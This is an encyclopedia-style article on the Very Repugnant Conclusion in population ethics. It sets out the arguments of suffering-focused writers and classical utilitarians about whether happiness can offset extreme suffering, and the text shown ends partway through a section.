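# The Very Repugnant Conclusion in the debate over s-risks and extinction

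## What the Very Repugnant Conclusion says

The Very Repugnant Conclusion is a result in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices about how many people will exist and how well they will live. It extends the Repugnant Conclusion, which the British philosopher Derek Parfit described in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). According to the Repugnant Conclusion, for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members have lives barely worth living. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius later pointed out that classical utilitarianism, which values an outcome by its total happiness minus its total suffering, has a stronger implication. The larger population could also include any number of people in extreme suffering and still be better, as long as it had enough people with lives barely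 worth living.

The Very Repugnant Conclusion bears on a practical disagreement about the long-term future. Some people work on reducing extinction risk, the probability that humanity dies out. Others work on s-risks. *S-risks* (2017), a talk from the Foundational Research Institute, which specialises in them, defines these as risks of severe suffering on a cosmic scale, far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. The talk mentions a future in which suffering fills a quarter of the universe and happiness the other three quarters. A classical utilitarian can regard that future as a success if the happiness is large enough. Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that give special priority to reducing suffering, including negative utilitarianism, which counts only suffering. Most of its adherents cannot regard that future as a success, and the Very Repugnant Conclusion is one of their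 main reasons for thinking that the classical utilitarian is wrong.

### From Parfit's conclusion to Arrhenius's

Both conclusions concern population axiology, a theory of which populations are better than others when they differ in number of lives and welfare. Welfare is how well a life goes for the person living it. It is positive if the life is worth living and negative if the life is worse than nothing.

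Classical utilitarianism leads to the Repugnant Conclusion by simple addition. Ten billion lives at a welfare of +100 add up to a trillion units, so more than a trillion lives at +1 have a higher total. Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, points out that Henry Sidgwick noticed this in 1874. Arrhenius (2013), in the encyclopedia entry *Repugnant Conclusion*, retells Parfit's argument for the same conclusion from principles that many non-utilitarians also hold. The argument starts with ten billion people at +100 and adds ten billion more at +80, without affecting anyone else. It is hard to see how the extra worthwhile lives could make things worse. A world in which all twenty billion are at +91 has a higher total and average and is more equal, so it seems better still. If the two steps are repeated often enough, everyone's welfare sinks towards zero while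 the population grows, yet each world seems no worse than the one before.

Most philosophers have agreed with Parfit that the Repugnant Conclusion is unacceptable, but a few, including J. L. Mackie, R. M. Hare, Torbjörn Tännsjö and Jesper Ryberg, have argued for accepting it. This was a problem for Arrhenius, who was working on proofs that no population axiology can meet a short list of plausible conditions. The existing proofs all relied on a condition that ruled out the Repugnant Conclusion, so anyone who accepted the conclusion could reject the proofs. Arrhenius wanted a condition that even these philosophers would find hard to give up.

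Arrhenius's replacement dates from a 2003 paper in a volume of essays in honour of the philosopher Lennart Åqvist. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius 2011) restates it. The Very Repugnant Conclusion is that, for any perfectly equal population with very high positive welfare and any number of lives with very negative welfare, some population consisting of those suffering lives and lives of very low positive welfare is better than the equal population, other things being equal.

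Avoiding the Very Repugnant Conclusion is a weaker demand than avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose a theory ranks the mixed population above the excellent one. Raising all the sufferers to lives barely worth living would surely improve the mixed population, so the theory would also rank a population of barely good lives above the excellent one, which is Parfit's conclusion. A theory that rejects Parfit's conclusion will therefore normally reject Arrhenius's as well. But as Arrhenius notes, one might accept the Repugnant Conclusion and still reject the Very Repugnant Conclusion, because suffering seems to deserve more weight than happiness.

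Teruji Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* (2016) makes the order of the terms in the definition explicit. For any number *n* of excellent lives and any number *m* of suffering lives at any negative welfare level *z*, there is a number *N* of barely good lives large enough to outweigh both the suffering and the loss of the excellent lives. *N* may depend on *n*, *m* and *z*, so a defender of the conclusion can choose it after the others are fixed. Making the suffering worse or more widespread therefore never refutes the claim, because the defender can choose a larger *N*. The claim also does not imply that some fixed number of mildly happy people could make up for unlimited torture.

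The definition also leaves open what it is like to live a life barely worth living. Parfit distinguished a "drab" version, where people have nothing bad in their lives and little that is good (his example was muzak and potatoes), from a "roller-coaster" version, where great goods only just exceed great evils. Arrhenius gives the example of sixty splendid years followed by twenty years of horrible suffering, which might leave lifetime welfare barely above zero. The definition considers only the lifetime total, so the compensating lives in the Very Repugnant Conclusion may themselves contain a great deal of agony.

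### A worked example

In world A, ten billion people have excellent lives. In world B, a hundred billion people have lives as bad as those in A are good, and another *N* people have lives barely worth living.

| Group | Number of lives | Welfare of each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A: excellent lives | 10 billion | +100 | +10¹² |
| World B: extreme suffering | 100 billion | −100 | −10¹³ |
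| World B: barely good lives | *N* | +1 | +*N* |

According to classical utilitarianism, World B is better when *N* − 10¹³ is greater than 10¹², so when *N* exceeds 1.1 × 10¹³ (eleven trillion). At that point, the people in extreme suffering make up less than 1% of B's inhabitants, but they outnumber the whole population of A ten to one.

The result doesn't depend on these particular figures. If there are *n* excellent lives with welfare *a*, *m* suffering lives with welfare −*s*, and *N* barely good lives with welfare *e*, the threshold for *N* is (*na* + *ms*)/*e*, which is finite as long as *e* is above zero. If the suffering were a hundred times worse, *N* would have to exceed about a thousand trillion, but the ranking would be the same. Arrhenius likewise points out that, given enough barely good lives, neither the depth of the suffering nor the number of sufferers can change the ranking.

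Three assumptions produce the result. One is that happiness and suffering lie on a single scale, so that for any amount of suffering, some amount of happiness is equal to it. In *Minimalist axiologies and positive lives*, Ajantaival (2021) calls axiologies "offsetting" if they weigh independent goods against independent bads in this way. He contrasts them with minimalist views, on which an outcome can be better only by containing less of something bad, such as suffering. On a minimalist view that counts suffering as bad, the eleven trillion mildly happy people do nothing to offset the torment of the hundred billion.

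The theory also has to add welfare up across people. An average view, which ranks populations by welfare per life, does no such thing: as *N* grows, the average in B creeps up towards +1 and never gets near the +100 of A. (Average views have serious troubles of their own, one of which comes up below.)

Finally, total value must have no upper limit. Suppose that extra happy people matter less and less as their number rises, so that all the barely good lives in B together can never contribute more than 10¹³. Then B never gets above zero, and A is better whatever *N* is. Diminishing value alone would not ensure this, because if the sum still grows without bound, B is still better than A once *N* is large enough. The thought experiment also stipulates that a population of any size is possible, and few people on either side object to this.

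The Very Repugnant Conclusion does not depend on weighting happiness and suffering equally, though equal weighting is part of the definition of classical utilitarianism. If every unit of suffering counts ten times, the threshold rises from 1.1 × 10¹³ to about 1.01 × 10¹⁴. If it counts a million times, the threshold is higher still, but finite. Arrhenius offers the idea that suffering deserves more weight as a reason to reject the Very Repugnant Conclusion while accepting Parfit's. For that reason to work, the idea has to mean that some suffering cannot be outweighed by any number of small goods, which is a much larger departure from classical utilitarianism than a fixed multiplier.

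### The comparison, the addition and the obligation

People who discuss the Very Repugnant Conclusion often conflate three claims. Arrhenius defined it as a comparison of two whole populations, A and B. Nobody moves from one to the other, and nobody in A loses anything for the sake of anyone in B. The two populations may have no members in common. "Better" means better all things considered, and "other things being equal" sets aside differences besides welfare that might matter, such as rights or broken promises.

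Classical utilitarianism also implies a separate claim, that adding miserable and happy lives together can improve a world that already exists. On this view, adding a hundred billion lives at −100 and more than ten trillion at +1 to any existing world is better than adding nobody. This is closer to the situation we face when thinking about the future, since a world already exists and the question is what gets added to it. Arrhenius's 2011 paper uses a version that compares two possible additions. He proposes that, for any existing population, there is some number of excellent lives and some number of horribly suffering ones such that adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the suffering ones along with any number of barely good lives. Thomas calls the denial of this "Very Repugnant Addition" and distinguishes it from the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

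Average views avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, but *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) proves that they cannot avoid its counterpart for adding people to an existing population. Suppose 1,000 lives at −10 already exist. Adding ten excellent lives at +100 brings the average to about −8.9, whereas adding 10,000 barely good lives at +1 brings it to zero, so the second addition is better on an average view. Even adding 10,000 lives at −1 is better on this view than adding the ten excellent lives, because it brings the average to about −1.8. A theory can therefore give the intuitive answer when two worlds are compared in isolation but a dreadful one when other people exist in the background.

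The remaining claim is that someone ought to bring world B about. A ranking of outcomes does not imply this without a further premise linking what is good to what people should do. Classical utilitarians usually supply one. Vinding (2022), in *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, recalls that when he was a classical utilitarian he agreed that "we ought to maximize the net amount of happiness minus suffering in the world." Even then, the duty is to choose the best option available, and B would rarely be that. Eleven trillion excellent lives, for example, would be far better than either A or B. The duty would require B only if the choice had narrowed to something like A and B.

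Non-utilitarians can more easily resist the obligation to create B. They could accept that B is the better outcome but hold that creating it is forbidden by a rule against inflicting agony on some people for the benefit of others. But Arrhenius observes that most people accept some duty to improve the world, at least when doing so breaks no such rule and requires little sacrifice. If that is right, a bad ranking of outcomes is a problem for nearly everyone.

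### How the term spread

In a 1998 essay quoted by Ajantaival, the philosopher Christoph Fehige asked how total utilitarians could avoid saying that enough barely acceptable lives compensate for creating many lives of pain and torture. Arrhenius named this the Very Repugnant Conclusion five years later, and for some time it was discussed mostly within academic population ethics.

In January 2019 Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, posted a short note on the discussion site LessWrong with the same title as Arrhenius's paper, *The Very Repugnant Conclusion*. He had not seen the idea mentioned much there and needed it for a follow-up post, *Synthesising divergent preferences*, about how an AI system might combine a person's conflicting moral views. In that post he imagines someone who accepts the logic of Parfit's argument for adding lives but recoils from both repugnant conclusions.

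Armstrong's wording differs slightly from Arrhenius's. In Armstrong's version, W1 is a world full of very happy people leading meaningful lives. W2 has a suffering population "much larger than the total population of W1", and everyone else in it has a life barely worth living, yet W2 is better according to total utilitarianism. Arrhenius allowed any number of sufferers and stated the conclusion without naming a theory, so that one could ask whether each theory implies it.

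Suffering-focused writers nonetheless adopted the LessWrong version. When Ajantaival quoted it in 2021, he inserted "purely" before "suffering people", which makes their lives bad throughout. Arrhenius required only that their lifetime welfare be very negative. Ajantaival also inserted "offsetting" before "utilitarianism", because a utilitarian who counts only suffering does not face the problem. He presented the conclusion alongside a case he considers an even stronger objection, "creating hell to please the blissful", in which the people who gain are already very happy.

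## The suffering-focused argument

Critics of negative utilitarianism compare a vast population of extremely happy people, each with one slight bad in their life, with a much smaller population in hell. If slight bads add up, enough of them come to more suffering than the hell contains, so the negative utilitarian has to prefer the hell. Magnus Vinding defends negative utilitarianism in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comparing repugnant conclusions* (2021). He replies that offsetting views, on which enough happiness can make up for any suffering, have a worse implication, which he introduced as "creating hell to please the blissful".

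### A utopia with one imperfect moment

Vinding imagines a utopia whose members enjoy the maximum possible pleasure, 100 units, for their entire lives, except for one brief moment at 99. Adding a smaller population of maximally hellish lives would somehow raise that moment to 100. According to classical utilitarianism, adding these lives is good if the utopia is large enough.

Suppose that 10¹⁵ people live in the utopia, and that removing the dip takes a billion hellish lives at −100,000 each. Each person in the utopia gains one unit, for a total of 10¹⁵. The hellish lives subtract 10⁹ × 100,000, or 10¹⁴. The total rises by 9 × 10¹⁴, so the utopia with the hell is better than the utopia without it. The break-even point is 100,000 blissful people for each person in hell. If the hellish lives were a thousand times worse, a utopia of more than 10¹⁷ people would still justify them.

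Vinding thinks this is far more damaging than the objection to negative utilitarianism, because of who benefits. In the critics' near-perfect paradise, each person has a moment that is bad overall, such as the −1 in +100, +100, −1, +100. Swapping that paradise for a small hell at least spares a vast number of people a little suffering. Vinding still finds the swap unacceptable and rejects the idea that mild suffering can add up to something worse than torment. In the utopia, by contrast, nobody suffers at any point, since 99 units is still almost perfect bliss. The hell therefore relieves no one's suffering, and Vinding calls its purpose "frivolous".

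The case also separates the objection to extreme suffering from other objections to the Very Repugnant Conclusion. A person might dislike Arrhenius's mixed population because it lacks the excellent lives, or because the lives meant to compensate for the suffering are barely worth living. Vinding's utopia keeps all its excellent lives and even improves them slightly, so anyone who still objects must be objecting to the hell.

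Both cases fall under the extended Very Repugnant Conclusion, which Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears defined in a 2018 working paper. *Minimalist extended very repugnant conclusions are the least repugnant* (Ajantaival, 2022) reprints their definition. An ε-change either raises one person's welfare by ε or adds one person with a lifetime welfare of ε, where ε is any small positive amount. The extended conclusion covers any number of excellent lives, any number of terrible lives at any negative welfare level, and any ε. The claim is that, for every such combination, there is some base population and some number of ε-changes for which adding the terrible lives and making the ε-changes is better than adding the excellent lives.

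If the base population is empty and every ε-change creates a new person, the extended conclusion is the same as Arrhenius's original. If the base population is already blissful and every ε-change makes one of its members slightly happier, it becomes Vinding's case. Vinding compares adding the hell with adding nobody, whereas in the extended conclusion the hell and the tiny gains together are better than adding excellent lives. A larger utopia can meet this stronger condition because it provides more tiny gains. Budolfson and Spears used the definition to argue that every plausible axiology implies something this repugnant, a claim that has become important to the classical utilitarian defence.

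### Rollercoaster lives

A classical utilitarian has to allow replacing each of world B's quiet lives with what Ajantaival calls a "rollercoaster life", Parfit's version of a life barely worth living in which great goods only just exceed great evils. This weakens any reassurance a defender might take from the worked example, where people in extreme suffering make up less than 1% of B.

Suppose each barely good life in world B contains 100 units of agony and 101 units of bliss. Each life still sums to +1, so B is still better than A. But each of B's more than eleven trillion barely good lives now contains as much suffering as a life in the tormented group, and B contains over a hundred times as much agony as before. Ajantaival also describes lives that repeat the Very Repugnant Conclusion within one person, with torment followed by a very long stretch of faint pleasure.

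The same substitution works for ε-changes. As Budolfson and Spears point out, a change that improves someone's life by ε could greatly increase their suffering while increasing their happiness by slightly more. Everyone in the base population could end up in terrible suffering and still count as beneficiaries.

A defender could reject the substitution by denying that a life with so much agony is worth living, however much bliss it also contains. A classical utilitarian cannot make this reply, because it implies that equal amounts of happiness and suffering within a life do not cancel out.

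### The Perfection Dominance Principle

In 2021 Anthony DiGiovanni turned the intuition against the Very Repugnant Conclusion into a general principle, which he called the Perfection Dominance Principle. Under this principle, a world A is no worse than a world B if everyone in A experiences arbitrarily great good and nothing bad, while B contains arbitrarily many beings who experience only arbitrarily great bad, possibly alongside others.

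This principle is modest. It does not require A to be better than B, and it is compatible with happy lives having value. Someone who accepts it can also think it is fine to create people whose lives contain a lot of suffering, provided they contain more happiness. Yet the Very Repugnant Conclusion violates it. Arrhenius's formulation covers any number of lives at any negative level, including lives of unbroken torment, and implies that a world containing these lives is better than the perfect world if it also contains enough barely good lives.

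The ordinary Repugnant Conclusion need not violate the principle, because Parfit's muzak-and-potatoes population contains nobody whose experience is purely bad. A philosopher who accepts that population must therefore still decide whether to accept the Very Repugnant Conclusion. DiGiovanni also considers a stronger principle, under which no world where many beings experience great bad is better than A, even if those beings also experience good. The Repugnant Conclusion violates this stronger principle if its lives are "rollercoasters" that contain great bad as well as good.

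DiGiovanni finds the stronger principle less obvious but still very plausible. His reason for wanting it is that philosophers who think a person is just a series of connected experiences may not see why it should matter whether the torment in B falls on beings who have only torment or on beings who also have joy. But if the boundaries between people don't matter, the "arbitrarily great" bad in B might consist of a vast number of pinpricks, and it is much less clear that B could never be better than a perfect world. DiGiovanni answers that only sufficiently intense suffering is beyond compensation. This is a lexical view, on which some bads are worse than any quantity of lesser ones, and such views have problems of their own.

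The principle makes the objection more precise but adds no independent evidence for it. Anyone willing to accept the Very Repugnant Conclusion will reject the principle for the same reasons. The principle is more useful against people who hope to keep most of classical utilitarianism and fix the part they find objectionable.

A popular repair gives suffering a fixed extra weight. As the worked example showed, this only raises the number of barely good lives required, and DiGiovanni takes that as a reason to adopt a stronger suffering-focused view. A fixed weight does not block Vinding's case either. With a weight of ten, the billion hellish lives exactly cancel the gains of the 10¹⁵ blissful people, so a slightly larger utopia would outweigh them. With a weight of a million, the utopia has to exceed 10²⁰ people. The weight also raises the amount of bliss that a rollercoaster life needs to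 be worth living. At ten to one, a life with 100 units of agony needs more than 1,000 units of bliss, so 101 units are no longer enough.

Another repair is to hold that only intense happiness can outweigh intense suffering. No quantity of muzak and potatoes could then outweigh torment. However, a life can contain intense happiness and still be barely worth living, if it also contains almost equally intense suffering. Enough of these lives would outweigh the torment, so the perfect world again ranks as worse. Ajantaival describes an equivalent problem for an existing population: adding hellish lives counts as an improvement if it gives each of sufficiently many people a moment of some higher pleasure in place of one that just fell short. Replacing happiness with knowledge, beauty, virtue or satisfied preferences does not help either. DiGiovanni argues that a version of the problem returns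 as long as enough of the good can outweigh any amount of suffering.

### Pleasure that relieves no one

Ajantaival argues that all these cases create "non-relieving goods" for some in exchange for unbearable suffering for others. A non-relieving good is a pleasure that does not ease anyone's burden. The hundredth unit of pleasure in Vinding's utopia is an example, unlike an evening with friends that lifts someone out of despair. Offsetting views nevertheless treat that hundredth unit as making up for another person's agony. Vinding's *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) has a chapter on the opposing claim, "Creating Happiness at the Price of Suffering Is Wrong".

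The Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Compensation Question* discusses the Very Repugnant Conclusion alongside several smaller cases. In one, from the philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld, we could take the resources used for surgical anaesthesia and spend them instead on a drug that gives already happy people a pleasure as intense as the pain the anaesthesia prevents. Most of us would keep the anaesthesia. The essay then changes the numbers and asks whether we would leave a few patients in pain to enhance the pleasure of a thousand Buddhist monks sitting in perfect serenity. In another case, from T. M. Scanlon, a technician is trapped in agony in a transmitter room during a World Cup broadcast. Stopping the broadcast would make the viewers less excited but cause them no distress, and the question is whether the number of viewers matters.

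Some of these cases are stronger evidence than others. When numbers and intensities are equal, keeping the anaesthesia shows only that suffering counts for more, which a finite weight can explain. The monks and the viewers are stronger evidence against offsetting, because their numbers can grow without limit. The essay's other examples include gladiatorial games and a man who tortures puppies so that he can enjoy chocolate. In both, the pleasure depends on cruelty, and a moral rule against cruelty would explain our reaction just as well.

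The diagnosis also depends on a disputed view of happiness. A classical utilitarian will say that the blissful person's extra pleasure is good for that person even if it relieves nothing, and that a good for one person can weigh against a bad for another. Ajantaival thinks we overestimate such goods because, when we hear about lives "full of love and accomplishment", we picture what those people would do for others. He asks us to imagine happy, isolated people who never affect anyone, and to suppose that we will forget having decided whether to create them. He finds nothing repugnant in not creating them. A reader who still thinks that something of great value would be missing has no reason to accept the diagnosis, so the suffering-focused side needs arguments that do not rely on it.

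### Mogensen's argument from milder lives

In *The weight of suffering* (2022), the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen derives the conclusion that some lives are so bad that adding even one of them makes any population worse, no matter how many good lives are added with it or how good they are. If a population of excellent lives is at least as good as an empty world, this rules out the Very Repugnant Conclusion for suffering that severe.

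The argument uses three structural principles. Any two populations are comparable, so that one is at least as good as the other (completeness). If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z (transitivity). And people whom a choice does not affect make no difference to which option is better (separability). Two further premises do most of the work:

- The torture premise: some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are almost but not quite worth living.
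- The outweighing premise: however many good lives we add to a population, adding enough bad lives with them makes the outcome worse, even if each bad life is only just not worth living.

Mogensen starts by extending the torture premise from ten billion tortured lives to one. Suppose one tortured life were at least as good as some number *k* of mildly bad lives. By separability and transitivity, two tortured lives would then be at least as good as 2*k* mildly bad ones, three at least as good as 3*k*, and so on up to ten billion, which contradicts the torture premise. Given completeness, one tortured life must therefore be worse than any number of mildly bad lives.

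By the outweighing premise, adding a trillion blissful lives to the world would be a change for the worse if enough mildly bad lives were added with them. One tortured life is worse than all those mildly bad lives together, as we have just seen, so adding it in their place would be worse still. The same reasoning applies to any number of blissful lives.

The proof is valid, but Mogensen acknowledges that its premises are open to dispute, and he doesn't endorse the conclusion himself. Classical utilitarians will reject the torture premise, since for them one life at −100,000 is exactly as bad as ten million lives at −0.01. The premise is itself lexical, because it ranks torture as worse than any quantity of mild suffering. The proof puts pressure on anyone who accepts this ranking to accept also that no amount of happiness can outweigh torture.

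One could instead reject the outweighing premise by holding that some lives are so good that they justify any number of lives slightly worse than nothing. Mogensen considers a theory on which deep goods, such as autonomy and meaning, always take precedence over trivial ones. Whether the premise holds matters a great deal, he notes, because the world contains about 10,000 trillion ants and 20 billion chickens. If their lives are slightly worse than nothing, the premise could make the present world bad on balance.

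Giving up completeness does less to avoid the conclusion. The conclusion then requires some large number of tortured lives rather than one, but even if that number were ten billion, it would be a tiny fraction of a future population that one estimate puts at 10²⁸.

Mogensen also doubts that the conclusion is attractive in its own right. Its supporters often appeal to Ursula K. Le Guin's story about Omelas, a joyful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child locked in a cellar. Mogensen thinks readers sympathise with those who leave because the city wrongs the child and its citizens are complicit. When he imagines the child in a distant country, with the joys of Omelas not depending on her misery but lost in any effort to save her, he loses the intuition that they could not justify her misery. Vinding replies, in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The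 weight of suffering"*, that the child's suffering, though horrific, is far milder than the worst suffering possible. A defender can set the threshold at much worse suffering. Vinding adds that destroying a city may be bad for reasons besides lost happiness, so a fairer test would ask whether to create Omelas and the child from nothing. Both points weaken Mogensen's counterexample, but neither gives a utilitarian a reason to accept the torture premise.

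### Whether utilitarianism requires offsetting

In 2025 Aaron Bergman argued that utilitarians do not have to accept that happiness can offset all suffering. He lists five standard premises of total utilitarianism: only consequences determine what is right, only welfare matters, everyone's welfare matters equally, the value of an outcome is the aggregate of individual welfare, and the best outcome is the one with the greatest aggregate. He argues that these premises imply that happiness can offset all suffering only if one adds an assumption about the structure of welfare, usually that every experience corresponds to an ordinary number on a single scale.

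His counterexample describes each world by a pair of numbers (*S*, *H*), where *S* counts instances of catastrophic suffering and *H* measures all other welfare. To combine two groups of people, we add their *S* values and their *H* values separately. Of two worlds, the one with the lower *S* is better, and *H* matters only when *S* is equal. The world (0, 5) is therefore better than (1, 10¹⁰⁰). This ranking is impartial and aggregative, and it always favours more welfare at a given level of *S*, yet no amount of *H* makes up for one more instance of catastrophic suffering.

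Utilitarians sometimes reply that a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that rational preferences must fit a single numerical scale. But the theorem assumes continuity, which means that for any good, middling and terrible outcome, some gamble between the good and the terrible is exactly as good as the middling one. Bergman denies this when the terrible outcome is catastrophic suffering. His position is coherent, but it commits him to prioritizing any reduction in the probability of such suffering, however small, over ordinary happiness.

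Bergman's logical point is sound, with two qualifications. Bergman uses "aggregation" to mean any impartial way of combining welfare that respects improvements for individuals, which is broader than the addition most utilitarians have in mind. Classical utilitarianism, as usually defined, also includes the claim that equal amounts of happiness and suffering cancel out. Bergman shows that this claim is an extra premise but doesn't settle whether it is true.

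To argue that it is false, Bergman imagines a perfectly rational and self-interested being that has to live through every life in an outcome. He asks whether it would accept seventy years of the worst conceivable torture in return for any amount of happiness afterwards. Bergman thinks he would refuse, and that perfect rationality would not change his mind. He calls this an intuition pump, not a proof. One critic replied that the being should accept, and that if ten billion years of bliss and 10¹⁰⁰ years seem equally inadequate, the refusal may only reflect our inability to grasp large numbers. Bergman later said the discussion had moved him some way towards thinking he was wrong about this second claim. He was troubled that suffering just below the threshold might feel almost the same as suffering just above it.

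## How classical utilitarians reply

According to Vinding, William MacAskill, the philosopher who wrote *What We Owe the Future* (2022), has called the Very Repugnant Conclusion the strongest objection to the view he favours. Defenders of classical utilitarianism argue that avoiding the conclusion has worse implications than accepting it. Some add that our horror at the conclusion is poor evidence against it.

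### From small trades to the Very Repugnant Conclusion

Arrhenius's 2003 paper proves that no population axiology can meet five conditions at once. One of the five is avoiding the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Thomas reconstructs the proof so that the conclusion follows from the other four:

- Egalitarian Dominance: of two equally large populations, each with perfect equality, the one with the higher welfare level is better.
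- Dominance Addition: an outcome gets no worse if everyone in it becomes better off and more people with lives worth living come into existence.
- General Non-Elitism: if one person drops slightly, raising enough worse-off people to that person's new level makes up for it.
- General Non-Extreme Priority: if one person drops slightly, from any level at all, raising enough other people from barely good lives to excellent ones makes up for it.

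The proof turns an excellent population into a very repugnant one in three moves. The figures below are roughly the smallest at which a classical utilitarian would accept each move. Applying the conditions one person and one small drop at a time requires larger, but always finite, numbers.

| Move | Population afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 billion at +100 |
| Everyone gains slightly, and people with barely good lives join them | 10 billion at +101; 11.19 trillion at +1 |
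| Some of the newcomers sink into torment while others rise to excellence | 111 billion at +101; 100 billion at −100; 10.99 trillion at +1 |
| The excellent lives sink and the barely good ones rise slightly | 100 billion at −100; 11.1 trillion at +2 |

The first move relies on Dominance Addition. The second relies on General Non-Extreme Priority. Here the welfare of each of the 100 billion people falls from +1 to −100 in small steps, and at each step enough other people's lives become excellent. The third relies on General Non-Elitism. Egalitarian Dominance ensures that the final world is strictly better than the first. None of these conditions refers to total welfare, so giving up utilitarian addition is not enough to avoid the result.

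Arrhenius presented his impossibility theorem as a problem for every theory. A classical utilitarian can read it as an argument for accepting the Very Repugnant Conclusion, because each of the theorem's other conditions seems more secure than our intuition about such a strange and enormous world.

Suffering-focused views give up General Non-Extreme Priority. The condition applies at every level of welfare, including the depths of torment, though it sounds mild because the drop is so small. Thomas compares the drop to the welfare a person gets from one gram of chocolate. The condition implies that making a tortured person's life slightly worse is acceptable if enough people who were not suffering move from barely good lives to excellent ones. On a minimalist view, those gains cannot compensate because they relieve no suffering. On a lexical view, the condition fails wherever a small drop crosses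 the line into suffering that nothing can outweigh. The theorem therefore has little force against someone who already rejects offsetting, and more against someone who accepts every small trade but rejects the conclusion those trades lead to.

Dominance Addition can also be challenged. In *One More Axiological Impossibility Theorem*, Arrhenius (2009) calls the 2003 paper's addition principle controversial and replaces it with a weaker condition. This condition requires only that there be some number of very bad lives such that adding any number of good lives is at least as good as adding those bad lives. Thomas found a mistake in the proof of the 2009 theorem. In the corrected version, adding suffering lives and barely good ones is better than adding excellent ones, but only given a background population that depends on how many people suffer and how badly.

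The proof also assumes that a finite number of slight decreases leads from an excellent life to a terrible one. Thornley, in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*, gives reasons to doubt this. One draws on Roger Crisp's story of a soul who must choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and that of an oyster, which has mild pleasures and lives as long as the soul likes. Each extra day improves the oyster's life by the same small amount, yet many people think no number of days would make it as good as Haydn's. Perhaps only love, autonomy or meaning could make up the difference, and perhaps these do not come in slight increments.

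Thornley describes a theory built on this idea, Lexical Totalism. Each life has one score for higher goods and another for lower goods, and the lower totals matter only when the higher totals are equal. A slight loss changes only the lower score, so no series of slight losses takes anyone from a barely good life into torment. The theory can accept all four conditions and still avoid the Very Repugnant Conclusion. But it offers suffering-focused writers less than they want, because enough excellent lives can still outweigh any amount of torment.

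Thornley then rules out this reply by restating the conditions in terms of risk. Instead of a slight drop in welfare, one person faces a slightly higher probability of a much worse life, and large enough benefits to others make up for it. Probabilities can rise from zero to one in small steps even if welfare can't fall in small steps. To avoid the conclusion, defenders of a lexical view have to hold that some very small increase in risk couldn't be justified by any benefit of the lesser kind.

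### Whether the intuition is reliable

Torbjörn Tännsjö (2020), in *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, argues that we should trust a moral intuition only if we still have it after learning where it came from. People who compare Parfit's two worlds may be asking which one they would rather live in, but that is irrelevant to which is better. They also cannot imagine what is at stake for billions of billions of people. Tännsjö suggests thinking of the smaller world as ten billion people who use up the Earth's resources and are the last generation, and of the larger one as humanity living modestly for millions of years. The intuition that the smaller world is better may then go away.

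Tännsjö extends this defence to the Very Repugnant Conclusion. He holds that if a conclusion is repugnant in itself, it should seem repugnant in every concrete version. In one version, ordinary people accumulate +1 over eighty years, while the badly-off people accumulate −1 every eighty years but live for many centuries. The badly-off people's lifetime welfare is therefore very low, even though no moment of their lives is terrible. Tännsjö finds this version no more repugnant than the ordinary Repugnant Conclusion. He concedes that a version in which people suffer terribly at every moment may seem repugnant, but he attributes this to a separate concern about intense suffering, which a theory can accommodate by giving such suffering extra weight.

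The harmless versions don't rescue the conclusion. It covers any number of lives at any negative level, so one unacceptable version is enough to refute it. Tännsjö acknowledges the same logical point about Parfit's conclusion. The extra weight he has in mind is gradual, not lexical, so it doesn't block the conclusion either. For the hellish version, his defence is essentially to accept the conclusion and doubt the intuition against it.

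Michael Huemer's defence of the Repugnant Conclusion, which the blog post *Utilitarianism wins outright part 8* quotes, leads to the Very Repugnant Conclusion only indirectly. Like Parfit, Huemer adds worthwhile lives and then evens out welfare, so nobody in the worlds he compares has a bad life. The argument itself supports only the Repugnant Conclusion, but Huemer says it suggests a broader principle, that a world is better with respect to utility if and only if its total utility is higher. This principle entails the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

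The post adds that people who already exist have won "the existence jackpot" and may undervalue marginal lives, and that humans are bad at grasping large numbers. These biases could also distort judgements in the opposite direction. Someone who cannot picture eleven trillion mild lives cannot picture a hundred billion lives of torment either, and few of the people judging these cases have experienced anything like the suffering in them. Difficulty with large numbers is a reason to be less confident in any verdict about world B, including the verdict that it is better.

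Surveys suggest that non-philosophers are also reluctant to trade suffering for happiness. In a 2022 study by the psychologist Lucius Caviola and colleagues, participants thought on average that a population needed at least three happy people for every unhappy one to be better than no population. They also wanted considerably more happiness than suffering when the two were equally intense. But they judged creating a happy person to be as good as creating an unhappy person was bad. In a pilot study, 172 people were asked how many generally happy people a new world would need to justify including ten who generally suffer. The median answer was a thousand, a ratio of 100 to 1.

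These ratios count against giving happiness and suffering equal weight, but they are finite, so the typical respondent accepted that happiness can offset some suffering. In world B of the worked example, people with barely good lives outnumber the tormented by 110 to 1, which is above the pilot's median. However, the respondents were thinking about happy people and ordinary sufferers, not barely good lives and torment. The jump from 3 to 100 also suggests that the answers depend heavily on how researchers frame the question.

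An informal 2015 poll by Brian Tomasik, a suffering-focused writer, comes closer to the disputed claim. About 45% of its 99 respondents said they would not endure one minute of intense suffering for any number of extra happy years, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*. The poll was small and concerned trades within one's own life. Evidence of this kind can show how common an intuition is, but it can't settle whether the intuition is a bias, which is what Tännsjö and Huemer dispute.

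### Whether every theory is repugnant

Spears and Budolfson argue in *Why the repugnant conclusion is inescapable* (2018) that all the leading population axiologies imply the Very Repugnant Conclusion, so it cannot count against any one of them. They develop the argument for economists in *Repugnant conclusions* (2021). Earlier definitions compare two populations with no members in common, but any real choice leaves many people unaffected, including everyone who has already died. Spears and Budolfson therefore allow an unaffected background population and call the result the unrestricted version of the conclusion.

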